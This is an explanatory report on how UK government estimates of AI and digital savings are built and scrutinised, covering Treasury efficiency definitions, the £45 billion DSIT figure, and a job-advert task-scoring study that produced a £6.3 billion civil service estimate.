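| Cash-releasing saving | The same work costs less | A department gives up a building it no longer needs | Yes |
| Productivity gain | Staff do more or better work for the same money | Ten people answer 150 queries an hour instead of 100 | No |
| Avoided cost | A department does not make a purchase it had expected to make | It needs 80 software licences, not the 100 it had forecast | Only compared with the forecast |
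| Reduced fraud | Less money goes to people with no right to it, or some of it comes back | A check stops a false claim | Yes, if the payment would otherwise have gone out |

In all four cases the service has to stay at least as good. Cancelling a programme saves money, but under HM Treasury's rules this is not an efficiency, because the public gets less. Delaying a project by six months doesn't count either, because the government still has to pay for it the following year.

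The Treasury says the difference between a cash-releasing saving and a productivity gain is "one of choice". In the queries example, a manager could keep all ten people and answer more queries, or answer the original 100 with seven people. The wage bill stays the same until somebody decides to employ fewer people. The Treasury mentions Scout, an AI tool that reads project documents for the experts who review major government projects and has cut review time by about half. The government could use the time saved to employ fewer reviewers or to have the same reviewers examine each project more closely, but it cannot count the same hour towards both.

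Avoided costs are the easiest to inflate because they depend on a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. If the department had forecast a need for 120 licences, its "saving" would have doubled without any change in what it bought. HM Treasury warns appraisers more generally that overestimating the cost of carrying on as before makes a project look better than it is. A technical note, *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025), states that avoided expenditure does not deliver cashable savings.

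Fraud is harder to classify. A department can count the money it has recovered, but it has to estimate the losses it has prevented, and HM Treasury refers officials to calculation methods approved by a panel at the Public Sector Fraud Authority. In appraisals, officials treat fraud differently from honest mistakes. If an AI tool stops £1 million of fraud, they count the whole sum as a benefit to society. Stopping £1 million of accidental overpayments helps the public finances just as much, but the people who would have received the money lose the same amount, so society saves only the cost of correcting the errors.

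Official definitions also differ on whether extra income counts as a saving. The College of Policing's *Appendix* (2026) lists income generation among cash-releasing benefits, but HM Treasury's efficiency framework excludes extra income from fees because it doesn't reduce spending. A police force that earned more from fees could therefore report a saving under the College's definition but not under the Treasury's.

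### Gross and net savings

A gross saving is a lasting fall in running costs, or the equivalent in staff time. The net saving is the gross saving minus the cost of achieving it. For an AI tool, that cost would include licences, training, technical support and any extra computing.

Departments have some discretion over which costs to include, so two departments could buy the same tool and report quite different net savings. Suppose a department has to replace an insecure computer system. A basic replacement costs £5 million, and one that also automates some of the work costs £7 million. Under HM Treasury's rules, the department can set only the extra £2 million against the staff savings, because it had to spend the first £5 million anyway. Where savings are a secondary aim of a project, officials may go further and count almost none of its cost against them, as long as they can justify this.

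A saving also has to be a saving for the public sector as a whole. If a welfare department's chatbot sent confused claimants to the local council for help, the department would have to subtract the council's extra costs from its own saving. When one department runs a system that saves money in others, each may record the same saving, so anyone adding up their figures has to remove the duplicates.

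### From minutes to money

Most claims about AI and office work start with minutes saved per person. Turning these into money takes several steps:

*Net value = staff × share who use the tool × time each user saves × share of that time put to useful work × pay − costs*

A hypothetical department with 1,000 employees buys an AI assistant for everyone, and 60% of them use it. Each user saves 30 minutes a day, or 100 hours over a working year of 200 days. They put half of that time to useful work and lose the rest in gaps too short to start anything new. An hour of work costs the department £30, including pension and other contributions. Licences, training and support cost £400,000 a year.

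| Step | Hours a year | Value at £30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the tool and no time is lost | 100,000 | £3,000,000 |
| Only 60% use it | 60,000 | £1,800,000 |
| Half of the saved time goes to useful work | 30,000 | £900,000 |
| After costs of £400,000 | – | £500,000 |

The department could truthfully say in a press release that the tool has the potential to save £3 million a year. Its staff are actually doing £900,000 worth of extra work, at a cost of £400,000. If the department removes no posts and ends no contracts, its spending rises by £400,000. The benefit may still be worth the money, but the finance ministry cannot recover any of it.

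To release cash, the department has to employ fewer people or buy less. At 1,500 hours a year for a full-time employee, 30,000 useful hours equal the work of 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs). But those hours are spread across 600 people, who each gain 15 useful minutes a day and probably do many different jobs. Managers would have to rearrange work between them before the department could employ fewer people.

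Suppose the department leaves ten posts unfilled as people retire. Each post costs £45,000, so the wage bill falls by £450,000 and total spending by £50,000. The department also gets £450,000 worth of extra work from the saved staff time that it has not converted into cash. The tool works and nobody has lied, but the cash-releasing saving is one-sixtieth of the £3 million in the press release.

The department could save cash more easily if the tool replaced something it buys. For example, ending a £500,000 contract for typing up recordings would cut spending by £100,000, even with every post still filled. Time savings are also easier to turn into cash when many people do the same work in the same way, because managers can add up small amounts of time across a team.

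The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, because the formula multiplies them. If each user saved 15 minutes instead of 30, and put a quarter of that time to useful work instead of half, the extra work would be worth £225,000 and the department would lose £175,000 a year. HM Treasury requires appraisers to work out how far a key assumption could fall before a project stopped being worthwhile. If each user saves 30 minutes, as first assumed, the department breaks even when staff put about 22% of that time to useful work.

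The *Digital and Data Benefits framework*, official guidance on AI projects, tells officials to identify the jobs that AI will affect, pick out the tasks, estimate the time they take and value the time saved at average salaries. It also tells them to test different rates of adoption and different time savings. But it assumes that automation frees staff for "higher-value work" and includes no step to check whether it does. It suggests counting the gain as a reduction in full-time equivalent staff only "in extreme cases", such as a chatbot that allows a call centre to close.

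The same guide's example of moving a service online needs similar care. The service handles 100,000 transactions a year, each costing £4 by phone, £8 by post or 25p online. If 10,000 phone users and 10,000 postal users switch to the website, the guide puts the benefit at £115,000. But those costs are averages that include call-centre agents and caseworkers. The department saves the full amount on 10,000 fewer phone calls only if it then employs fewer people to answer the phone.

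In one of the guide's case studies, Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity, reportedly used an AI system to cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000, and moved advisers from its contact centre to the front line. If the £500,000 included the pay of those advisers, whom the charity still employs, it has saved less than the two figures suggest, though it may be making much better use of their time.

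### Potential savings and forecasts

A potential saving is an estimate of what an organisation could save if it adopted a technology fully. Nobody has promised to achieve it by any date, so under the six questions for testing a promise it has no actor and no deadline, even when the sum is exact. The £6.3 billion a year that the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* gives for AI in the civil service is a potential saving.

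A forecast saving is one that somebody expects to make in a particular year. HM Treasury asks departments to place each cash-releasing saving on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, officials have a basic idea and a rough profile of the savings. By level 3, they have a final plan that everyone involved has agreed to carry out. Savings at levels 0 to 3 are forecasts. At level 4, the project has produced what it was supposed to, and at level 5, the department's actual spending has fallen. The Treasury groups levels 4 and 5 together as "actual savings", even though a department at level 4 can have finished installing a system without yet spending any less.

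*The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, estimates that AI could save around a fifth of the public-sector workforce's time. It puts the net saving at £10 billion a year by the end of one parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next, but only "if the government chooses to bank these time savings" and employ fewer people.

British departments have also worked with the Office for Value for Money, a temporary Treasury unit, on plans for almost £14 billion of efficiencies a year by 2028–29. The plans cover areas from property to procurement, so AI accounts for only part of the total. These planned savings are much firmer than potential ones because each department has a target and a published plan, and must report its progress in its annual accounts from 2026–27. But the official definition of an efficiency includes productivity gains,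 so the Treasury may not be able to take back the full £14 billion.

Plans for later years are less firm, because some of the government's *10 Year Efficiency Projections* assume investment that has no budget yet. The projections include this investment because departments have confirmed they would prioritise it in a future settlement.

Fiscal forecasters are stricter. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces Britain's official forecasts of public spending, tax revenue and borrowing. Its *Approach to incorporating the effect of policy decisions in the forecast* (2010) allows a policy into the forecast only once the government has announced it firmly and in enough detail to quantify its effect. HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) contains a similar test. If a decision's effect cannot be quantified "with reasonable accuracy", the OBR notes it as a risk and leaves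 it out of the figures.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) normally bases its forecast of departmental spending on the limits the Treasury sets for each department, usually for at least three years. If AI saves a department £10 million and its limit stays the same, the department can spend the money on something else, and total public spending does not change. If the Treasury lowers the limit by £10 million, the forecast normally falls, even if the AI tool has yet to save anything. The OBR can still predict an overspend if it doubts that a department will keep within its limit.

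The OBR also checks the government's estimates of what individual tax and spending measures would cost or save. Before the October 2026 Budget, OBR staff asked for more information about, or changes to, many of the draft estimates. They could not check an estimate of potential savings across the whole public sector in the same way, because it would not be tied to a specific measure.

Forecasters can still consider what technology might do. In the baseline of the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), health spending rises from 8% of GDP in 2030–31 to 13% in 2075–76. It reaches only about 9% in an alternative scenario where the health service avoids cost pressures other than ageing, for instance because technology makes its staff more productive. The OBR describes such scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. In *Fiscal Policy*, a written answer to parliament, the Treasury minister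 Reynolds (2025) called the size and timing of any boost from AI to productivity across the economy "highly uncertain".

### Gains that release no cash

Officials should also count benefits that save no cash. A hospital that reads scans sooner with the same staff and budget saves no money, but some of its patients will start treatment earlier. HM Treasury tells appraisers to count benefits to everyone who lives in the country, whether or not the government gets any money back.

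The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* has formulas for such gains. For shorter waits, officials multiply the total number of days saved by the value of having the service a day sooner. If 100,000 people received their passports five days earlier and each day was worth £1 to them, the benefit would be £500,000. For accuracy, officials multiply the fall in the number of errors by the average cost of correcting one or the average harm to the person affected. According to the guide, automated tools sometimes make more wrong decisions, in which case the same formula gives a loss.

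These values are much less certain than a change in a wage bill. Passports aren't priced by the day, so officials have to estimate the £1, perhaps from a survey, and a small change in it changes the total a lot. HM Treasury also requires them to reduce expected benefits and raise expected costs to allow for optimism, ideally using the organisation's own past errors, but a department buying its first AI tool will have little record of these.

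Extra output is also valuable only if somebody needs it. A team that can answer 150 queries an hour helps the public if callers have been waiting on hold. If only 100 people call each hour, the extra capacity is worth nothing until managers find other work for the team or reduce its size. A department can show which has happened by reporting waiting times and error rates alongside its spending, without converting everything into pounds.

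## How the United Kingdom arrived at £45 billion a year

The £45 billion a year that British ministers hoped to gain from digital technology is a potential saving, with no target date and nobody responsible for achieving it. The figure appeared in DSIT's *State of digital government review*, a survey of how well public bodies use technology, published on 21 January 2025. DSIT estimated that "full potential digitisation" of public services could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4–7% of public spending. AI accounts for only part of this total, which also includes simpler procedures, online forms and automatic fraud checks.

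The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called it a "jackpot for the public sector if we get technology adoption right", according to Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*. Over the next few months, members of both houses of Parliament asked where the number came from, and most of what outsiders know about the method comes from the answers.

### Three sources of savings

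Lord Agnew, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked for a breakdown. Baroness Jones, a DSIT minister, supplied one on 1 April in a written answer, DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025). On 10 April Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, wrote a longer explanation to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The letter, listed in Parliament's records as the committee's *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* (2025), became public on 25 April.

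| Source of benefit | Estimate per year | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying and automating work | £36 billion | £72 billion |
| Moving services to cheaper online channels | £4 billion | – |
| Reducing fraud and error | £6 billion | – |
| Total | £46 billion | £82 billion, if the other two stay the same |

The upper bound comes from Clark's letter, which Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes in detail, and it probably explains the range of 4–7%. £46 billion is 4% of £1.15 trillion, and £82 billion is 7% of £1.17 trillion, so officials seem to have divided both totals by roughly the same sum. That sum is close to everything the British state spends, including pensions and debt interest.

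On that reading, ministers publicised the cautious end of their range. But £72 billion is exactly twice £36 billion, which suggests that officials doubled or halved one number to get the other rather than estimating each separately. Even £36 billion is cautious only by comparison, because it assumes that public bodies digitise as fully as they can.

Clark also wrote that AI could reduce "current baseline spend" by 31%. The baseline cannot be all public spending, since 31% of that would be more than £350 billion. It would be about £116 billion if the 31% saving is the £36 billion, or about £232 billion if it is the £72 billion. Nobody can judge whether 31% is reasonable without knowing which spending it applies to.

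The £4 billion looks ambitious next to other figures in the review. HMRC, the tax authority, handles 37 million calls and 17 million letters a year, and DVLA, the vehicle licensing agency, processes 45,000 items of post a day. At the official example prices of £4 per call, £8 per letter and 25p per online transaction, moving all these calls and letters online would save less than £400 million a year, under a tenth of the £4 billion. Tax queries may well cost more than the example prices, and hospitals and councils also handle calls. Even so, the government would need similar savings in many other services to reach £4 billion.

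The £6 billion combines fraud with honest mistakes, which the Treasury's appraisal rules value differently.

### From the civil service to the whole public sector

The estimate began as internal work by the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a unit that oversaw technology across government until ministers merged it into a larger Government Digital Service. Jones and Clark described the scope of that work differently. Jones answered that officials analysed the civil service, "scaled" the results to the wider public sector and added case studies. Clark wrote that the original analysis covered central government, the NHS and the police.

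Civil servants make up fewer than one in ten of the roughly six million people who work in the public sector, so on Jones's account most of the £45 billion is extrapolation. With the NHS and the police included, officials would have started from close to half of the workforce.

Either way, they had to assume that schools and councils resemble the bodies they had examined. Schools and benefits offices both have staff who fill in forms, but teachers spend most of the day with pupils. Only 2% of council staff work in digital and data roles, compared with about 6% in central government, so councils would probably find it harder to automate the same amount of work.

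Politico used freedom of information requests to obtain part of the analysis, which estimated how much of each civil service grade's work DSIT considered routine and so open to automation. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports shares of 62% for administrative assistants, the most junior grade, 48% for executive officers, and 0% for senior civil servants. It gives 43% and 23% for the two grades above executive officer, but assigns the higher figure to the more senior of the two, which is probably a mistake.

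An analyst can turn shares like these into money by multiplying them by the number of staff in each grade and their pay. A hypothetical office might have ten administrative assistants who cost £30,000 each a year and ten executive officers who cost £40,000 each. The assistants' routine work would be worth £186,000 a year and the officers' £192,000, which together make up 54% of the pay bill. The office could save that much only if AI did all the routine work and managers then cut the staff by about half.

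The weakest step is the assumption that routine work is the work AI can do. Government Transformation says that this needs much more testing, and that AI might also take over some work that isn't routine. The shares could therefore be too low or too high. The 0% for senior civil servants is hard to believe, since they too read long briefings and answer emails. Some public bodies also group several grades together, so the model does not show clearly where jobs might be lost.

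At £45,000 a post, the £36 billion would pay 800,000 people, about an eighth of the public sector workforce. To turn even half of it into cash, the government would have to do without 400,000 posts or save the same amount on what it buys.

### What ministers did not supply

Clark's letter contains no date for reaching £45 billion a year. Ministers had no "specific timeframe for realisation" and expected the benefits "over the long term", so no future minister can be held to a deadline.

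They also did not know what it would cost. Jones wrote of "substantial, bespoke investment" and Clark of further work with departments to find out how much. The review gives a rough idea of the cost. Public bodies spent about £26 billion on technology in 2023, around 30% less than comparable organisations. Matching those organisations' spending would take about £11 billion more a year, a quarter of the promised benefit. DSIT also reported that only 9% of the government's major technology programmes were rated "green", meaning success was highly likely, so some of the extra money would probably go on projects that fail.

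Jones said only that "a sizable proportion" of the £45 billion was cash-releasing, meaning that it would reduce spending. Ministers were asked in a follow-up question for the size of that share, the investment needed and a full breakdown by department and public body. They gave none of these in their reply of 14 May, DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025), which has the same title as Jones's first answer. They wrote that the estimate was meant to "highlight the value at stake" and that the Government Efficiency Framework did not require them to publish or break down such figures.

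They may be right about the framework. But Jones had called the work a "bottom-up analysis", which means adding up separate estimates for particular jobs or organisations, so DSIT must have had some breakdown and chosen not to publish it.

In April Jones had also promised to publish a more detailed methodology online "in due course". The May reply did not repeat this promise and referred only to the details already in the review, which had prompted the questions. Clark had told the committee that the Government Digital Service was working with academics to strengthen the method and intended to publish peer-reviewed findings. DSIT also mentioned releasing the model's code but set no date. Officials later gave a separate, much narrower estimate of £6.3 billion for AI in the civil service.

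### How the Treasury treated the figure

Members of Parliament twice asked the Treasury whether it was relying on the £45 billion a year. The first question was whether the Spring Statement or the March forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had included it. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, did not say yes or no. In HM Treasury's *Electronic Government* (2025), he described the figure as "long-term potential benefits" and left judgements about the public finances to the OBR. The OBR's rules would have kept such an estimate out of the forecast anyway.

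The second question was why the figure was missing from the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Treasury, replied in HM Treasury's *Public Sector* (2025) that it was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits". He then cited a firmer figure, the savings and efficiencies of at least 5% that every department had to deliver by 2028–29, with targets agreed with the Office for Value for Money. Departments' plans total almost £14 billion a year.

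| | Digital estimate | Departments' efficiency plans |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per year | Over £45 billion | Almost £14 billion |
| By when? | No date | 2028–29 |
| Who must deliver it? | Nobody named | Each department |
| What does it cover? | Digital technology across the public sector | Efficiencies of all kinds in government departments |
| How much is cash? | "A sizable proportion" | Not fixed; includes productivity gains |
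| How will outsiders check? | No method given | Departments' annual accounts |

The efficiency plans total less than a third of the £45 billion, even though they cover more than technology. This is partly because the digital estimate also includes councils and other bodies outside central government. But the Treasury had good reason to want as much of the £45 billion as possible, and it still set far lower targets for departments. Those targets are a better guide to what finance officials expected by the end of the decade.

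### Objections from inside and outside government

Laura Gilbert set up the government's Incubator for AI and left Downing Street in January 2025. She was still advising DSIT one day a week when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned her that March (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Computer Weekly quotes her as calling the method "perfectly good" but the result "a guess", because such savings are difficult to measure.

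Gilbert expected some quick gains from large, simple projects that did not depend on old computer systems. She expected what she called a long tail to follow, where a team might work for a year and a half to save 1% when it could have been doing something more useful. She did not think anyone would ever announce that the government had reached £45 billion.

Her argument weakens the estimate more than her polite verdict on the method suggests. The total is based on "full potential" digitisation, so it includes the long tail of projects. If many of those are not worth doing, a sensible government would stop well short of £45 billion.

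Richard Pope, a consultant and the first product manager of the government website GOV.UK, thought it was "really hard to digitise an analogue service and not save money". But he added, according to Computer Weekly's *Government needs to fix tech staff hiring process says Whitehalls AI boss*, that projects designed to save money tend to work badly for the public. He also worried that ministers had made AI "synonymous with savings" when ordinary digital work and better design would produce some of those savings.

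The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later heard an example of such ordinary work (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Jason Liggins runs Crown Hosting Data Centres, a company part-owned by the Cabinet Office that moves public bodies' computers out of cupboards and small server rooms into large data centres. He said that the welfare department, DWP, saves £150 million a year this way, by its own figures. Liggins has a service to sell, and he could not tell an MP what total the saving came from. Even if his figure is exact, the Treasury got none of the money back, because DWP spent it on moving more of its systems to the cloud.

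Researchers at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, raised two further problems. Giles Wilkes told Politico that automation often creates new demand and could lead to more layers of management. If reports become easier to write, officials may ask for more of them. Nick Davies told the committee that data on government contracts and spending was "mixed at best", and that he had no exact figure for what the state spends on technology.

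Davies's point makes the £45 billion hard to verify even in principle. To work out a net saving, the government has to know what it spent on the technology and what the service cost before, and it knows too little about either. Central departments spent an estimated £450 billion on day-to-day costs in 2024–25, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) found that they mostly track overall totals and lack a detailed understanding of costs. Parliamentarians asked for the method behind another figure, a "curiously specific" 26 minutes saved per person per day, in *AI efficiencies* (2026), a House of Commons letter to a department's most senior civil servant.

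### The committee's verdict and the government's reply

When Clark's letter came out in April 2025, Onwurah welcomed the greater openness but was concerned about the missing timetable and the reliance on "extrapolations and assumptions". *Rewiring the state* (2026), the final report of her Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, came out on 3 June and was much harsher. It lists four barriers to digital government, which are old systems, dependence on a few suppliers, dependence on foreign technology, and "hype". Its example of hype is "a supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving".

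The committee thought such projections confused and demoralised civil servants, made the government's case less credible, and led officials to expect more reward for optimism than for honesty or results. It found no clear plan for achieving the government's vision and thought the official roadmap needed overall measures of progress.

"Hype" fairly describes Kyle's "jackpot" remark, but it is less fair to the review, where DSIT wrote of benefits that "could be achieved" with full digitisation. Ministers dropped that condition too easily in public. In their defence, which the committee's summary does not mention, a large estimate can persuade a finance ministry to pay for the dull work of replacing old systems, and the Treasury did promise a "step change" in digital investment in the Spending Review. But an estimate used to request funding should at least include the amount needed.

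The government's reply was due by 20 July 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). The day after that deadline, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that DSIT, which had published the estimate, would merge with the business department and that responsibility for digital policy would return to the culture department, DCMS. The unit that had produced the estimate no longer existed by then. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the future home of the Government Digital Service was unclear.

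The committee described the reply on 22 October in UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), which does not mention the £45 billion. The government wrote that its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures for digital spending, and that it would consider improvements "over time". It also did not take up the recommendation to appoint a chief digital officer at the most senior civil service grade, who could have been answerable for digital savings. Onwurah called it "concerning" that ministers who wanted taxpayers to fund technology could not show where the money was going.

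The reply contained one promise with a deadline, that the government would produce an action plan for a taskforce on old computer systems by the end of 2026. Old systems made up an estimated 28% of central departments' systems in 2024.

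## Estimates made by scoring the tasks in each job

AI could save the civil service an estimated £6.3 billion a year, much less than the £45 billion for digital technology as a whole, but outsiders can see how officials reached the smaller figure. The Government Digital Service (GDS) bases it on a December 2025 paper, which Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) revised the following August as *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*. They used a language model to score how far AI could do each task in civil service job adverts, then converted the scores into salaries. GDS has put the method online so that departments can apply it to their own job descriptions, according to the *Digital and Data Benefits framework*.

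### From job adverts to pounds

Many earlier studies of AI and jobs used standard lists of occupations, which give every economist the same duties. When Ledingham and colleagues tried two such lists, an economist's tasks scored an average of 0.65 with the American list, O\*NET, and 0.74 with the international one, ISCO-08. Researchers often treat a job as automatable if it scores about 0.7 or more, so the choice of list alone could decide whether a study classes economists as automatable. The civil service adverts included 2,773 economist posts with widely varying tasks, which is a good reason to base estimates on adverts instead.

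The December calculation has five steps:

1. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracted 1,542,411 tasks from 193,497 adverts, or about eight per job. The adverts came from 37 departments and agencies and dated from January 2019 to December 2024.
2. It gave each task an exposure score from 0 to 1. Tasks that scored at least 0.7 counted as highly exposed.
3. The researchers divided each job's working week between its tasks. Adverts rarely show how long a task takes, so they assumed that each task took three-quarters as much time as the one listed before it.
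4. They worked out how much of the week went on highly exposed tasks and valued that time at the job's salary.
5. They reweighted the adverts to represent the whole civil service of 516,150 full-time equivalents (FTEs).

In the third step, the share of time spent on task number *t* is:

*D(t) = 0.75ᵗ⁻¹ ÷ (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …), with one term in the brackets for each task in the job*

The fourth step adds up the shares of the highly exposed tasks:

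*H = the sum of D(t) for all tasks that score 0.7 or more*

What happens next depends on a threshold, θ, which the researchers set at 80%. If *S* is the salary:

*If H is at least θ: cost reduction = S*

*If H is above zero but below θ: productivity gain = H × S*

A job with no highly exposed tasks adds nothing to either total.

The reweighting corrects for departments that place more or fewer adverts than their share of staff would suggest. The welfare department, DWP, employs 16.4% of civil servants but placed only 3.2% of the adverts, so the first adjustment multiplies the weight of its adverts by about five. The Ministry of Defence employs 6.8% of civil servants but placed 16.7% of the adverts, so its adverts lose more than half their weight. The researchers made the same correction for grades and professions, and repeated all three until the weights settled. This corrects the mix of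 departments, grades and professions, but it can't show whether the advertised jobs in each group resemble the jobs of people who have been in post for years.

### A visa casework job

Ledingham and colleagues illustrate the formulas with a visa casework job that costs £38,680 a year in salary.

| Task, in the order of the advert | Score | Share of time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process visit visa applications | 0.8 | 30% | £11,604 |
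| Run remote printing for migration casework | 0.9 | 23% | £8,896 |
| Decide complex visa applications | 0.6 | 17% | £6,575 |
| Introduce new services | 0.4 | 13% | £5,028 |
| Manage change in the decision centre | 0.3 | 10% | £3,868 |
| Advance the organisation's staff agenda | 0.2 | 7% | £2,707 |

Only the first two tasks score at least 0.7. They take 53% of the time, so *H* is 0.53. That is below the 80% threshold, so the job adds a productivity gain of £20,500. If the threshold were 53% or lower, it would instead add a cost reduction of £38,680, its whole salary. The formula would then count the work of deciding complex applications as eliminated with the post, although the AI would be no more capable and somebody would still have to do that work.

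Other small changes also affect the estimated gain. If the model had given the complex applications 0.7 instead of 0.6, the gain would have been about £27,000. If all six tasks took equal time, it would have been about £12,900.

### The totals and how far they move

| Share of time on highly exposed tasks | FTEs | What the estimate counts | Annual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 34,182 | The whole salary | £1.1 billion |
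| Some, but under 80% | 392,065 | 5.2 million hours freed each week | £5.2 billion |
| None | 89,901 | Nothing | – |

The researchers put the total civil service salary bill at about £20 billion, so £6.3 billion is around 31% of it. The 31% of "baseline spend" in Feryal Clark's letter to MPs may therefore refer to civil service pay.

The 5.2 million hours a week equal the working time of about 140,000 people at 37 hours each. With the 34,182 posts added, the estimate covers about a third of the civil service's time. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* repeats the 5.2 million hours but omits "per week". Reading the figure as annual would imply that an official's time is worth £1,000 an hour.

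The threshold has the largest effect on how the money is divided between cost reductions and productivity gains. At 30% or below, cost reductions exceed £10 billion, but Ledingham and colleagues think it unrealistic to abolish a job because AI could do 30% of it. At 60% or above, productivity gains are worth more than cost reductions. Ledingham and colleagues chose 80% because earlier studies had used about 70%, which makes their choice cautious.

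The estimate also depends on the cut-off score for tasks. If time on tasks that scored between 0.5 and 0.7 also counted, the productivity gains could reach £10 billion. The assumption about the order of tasks has less effect. Assuming equal time for every task barely changes the total, and giving even more weight to the first tasks mainly raises the cost reductions.

These tests show how much the total changes when the researchers change their settings. Checking the assumptions behind those settings requires evidence from outside the model.

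### Whether adverts show what people do all day

Managers write job adverts to attract applicants, so the adverts may dwell on the interesting parts of a job. Ledingham and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their estimate could be too low as a result, because adverts tend to leave out the routine administration that AI handles best. That is plausible, but adverts can also omit conversations, interruptions and awkward cases that AI handles badly. The oldest adverts were almost seven years old when the paper came out, and some of those jobs will have changed.

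The assumption about order rests on advice for employers and on conversations with hiring managers, who said they often list important tasks first. However, important tasks do not always take much time. Approving a budget, for example, may be the most important thing a manager does and take two days a year.

The way the model splits up a job can also change the result. In a check on 200 adverts, it found 12 tasks on average where a human reader found eight, because it broke long sentences into separate duties. The formula gives the first of six tasks 30% of the week. If the model split that task in two, the halves would together get about 50%, although the job had not changed. Errors like this may partly cancel out over 193,497 adverts, but a department that used the method to decide which posts to redesign would be relying on far fewer adverts.

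Asking people how they spend their time avoids the problem. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with the Office for National Statistics and the transport department to score 91 activities from a survey of how public-sector staff use their time. They found that generative AI could support 41% of the work, according to BABL AI's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. The survey is better evidence of how staff spend their time than the order of tasks in a job advert, but the 41% figure is weaker evidence of time saved, because a tool can support a task without making it much shorter.

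### Whether the scores predict what AI can do

The December scores came from prompting one model for a score of "potential automation of the task with GPT technology", without testing AI on any of the tasks. The prompt did not define automation or set a standard of quality, so a score of 0.7 could mean that AI can do 70% of the task, or that it has a 70% chance of doing all of it.

This difference changes the salary estimate. If a score measures how much of a task AI can do, the December formula counts too much time for a task scored 0.7, because it includes all of it, and too little for a task scored 0.6, because it includes none. In the August revision, Ledingham and colleagues define the score as the share of a task's content that current AI could perform, and multiply each job's salary by its average score. The visa job would then contribute about £25,000. For the civil service as a whole,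 this method gives £7.5 billion, or 36% of a salary bill of £21.1 billion. The researchers describe that figure as the scale of technically exposed work, not realised savings.

They also compared the December scores with those given to 100 tasks by four people who work on AI (one academic and three civil service data scientists). The model ranked the tasks in a similar order to the humans, with an average correlation of 0.67, but tended to give higher scores. The humans disagreed with one another a good deal, which the researchers took as a reason to prefer a model's greater consistency.

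A model's scores can still be consistently too high, and the estimate depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. The model mostly gave scores in steps of 0.1. If the human scorers were right and the true scores were one step lower, every task at exactly 0.7 would drop out of the total. The choice of model can have a similar effect. Of three other models that scored one department's adverts in December, Mistral's gave consistently lower scores in the upper half of the scale. The August paper cites a study in which three leading models, given the same instructions, produced average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6.

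The August version covers 283,484 job adverts and 2.7 million tasks, averages the scores of eight models, and uses a more carefully tested prompt. One of the main findings also changed. In December, exposure seemed to depend much more on a job's grade than on its department or profession, with junior staff the most exposed. By August, exposure varied more between departments and professions than between grades. A minister who had used the December result to plan cuts to junior grades would have had to reconsider within eight months.

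Some evidence links the scores to actual changes in recruitment. Ledingham and colleagues compared recruitment for 949 combinations of department, profession and grade before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the second year after the release, groups whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 10.4% fewer job postings. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that AI caused the fall. Departments short of money might have cut the same administrative posts anyway.

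The December scores are also out of date, because they come from an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and AI has improved greatly since then. Current systems can probably do many of the tasks that scored 0.5 or 0.6, so £6.3 billion is probably too low as a measure of what AI could technically do. Even with better models, it remains unclear how a department would use the time saved or what it would have to pay to save it.

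### What freed time is worth and what adoption costs

Five-sixths of the £6.3 billion, or £5.2 billion, is the value of time that staff could spend on something else. The estimate counts every freed hour at full pay, which assumes that no time is lost and that the new work is worth as much as the old. If staff put only half of the time to useful work, the £5.2 billion falls to £2.6 billion. Ledingham and colleagues also note that there is no productivity gain if a worker takes a saved half-hour as free time.

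The amounts of time are also very large. The 5.2 million hours a week come to about 13 hours for each of the 392,065 FTEs, roughly six times the 26 minutes a day that officials reported saving in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot.

The researchers asked the model to choose the best remaining task in each job to see where the time might go. In December it favoured work with people, with the average official spending 91 more minutes a week dealing with outside partners and colleagues and 72 more leading a team. When the researchers let the model invent new tasks, risk management grew from 9% to over 21% of working time, largely because people had to check the AI's work.

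The August results are less attractive because the model, asked to redesign 10,000 roles, mostly replaced exposed tasks with reviewing AI output and proposed filling the freed time mainly with routine reporting and monitoring. In its redesigns, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while checking and assurance rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. Real managers may choose better, but when an official checks a report instead of writing it, the department gains only the difference in time between the two tasks.

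The £1.1 billion of cost reductions is closer to an actual budget saving, because it would come from removing posts. But the formula counts the whole post as removed even if a fifth of the work remains. For 34,182 posts, that could leave the work of up to 6,800 people with nobody to do it. In the August data, differences between tasks in the same role also account for 65.3% of the variation in exposure, so a department would often have to combine the remaining work from several jobs before it could remove one.

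The estimate is too low because it counts only salaries and omits pension and national insurance contributions, which can add as much as 40%. With those included, removing the 34,182 posts could save about £1.5 billion.

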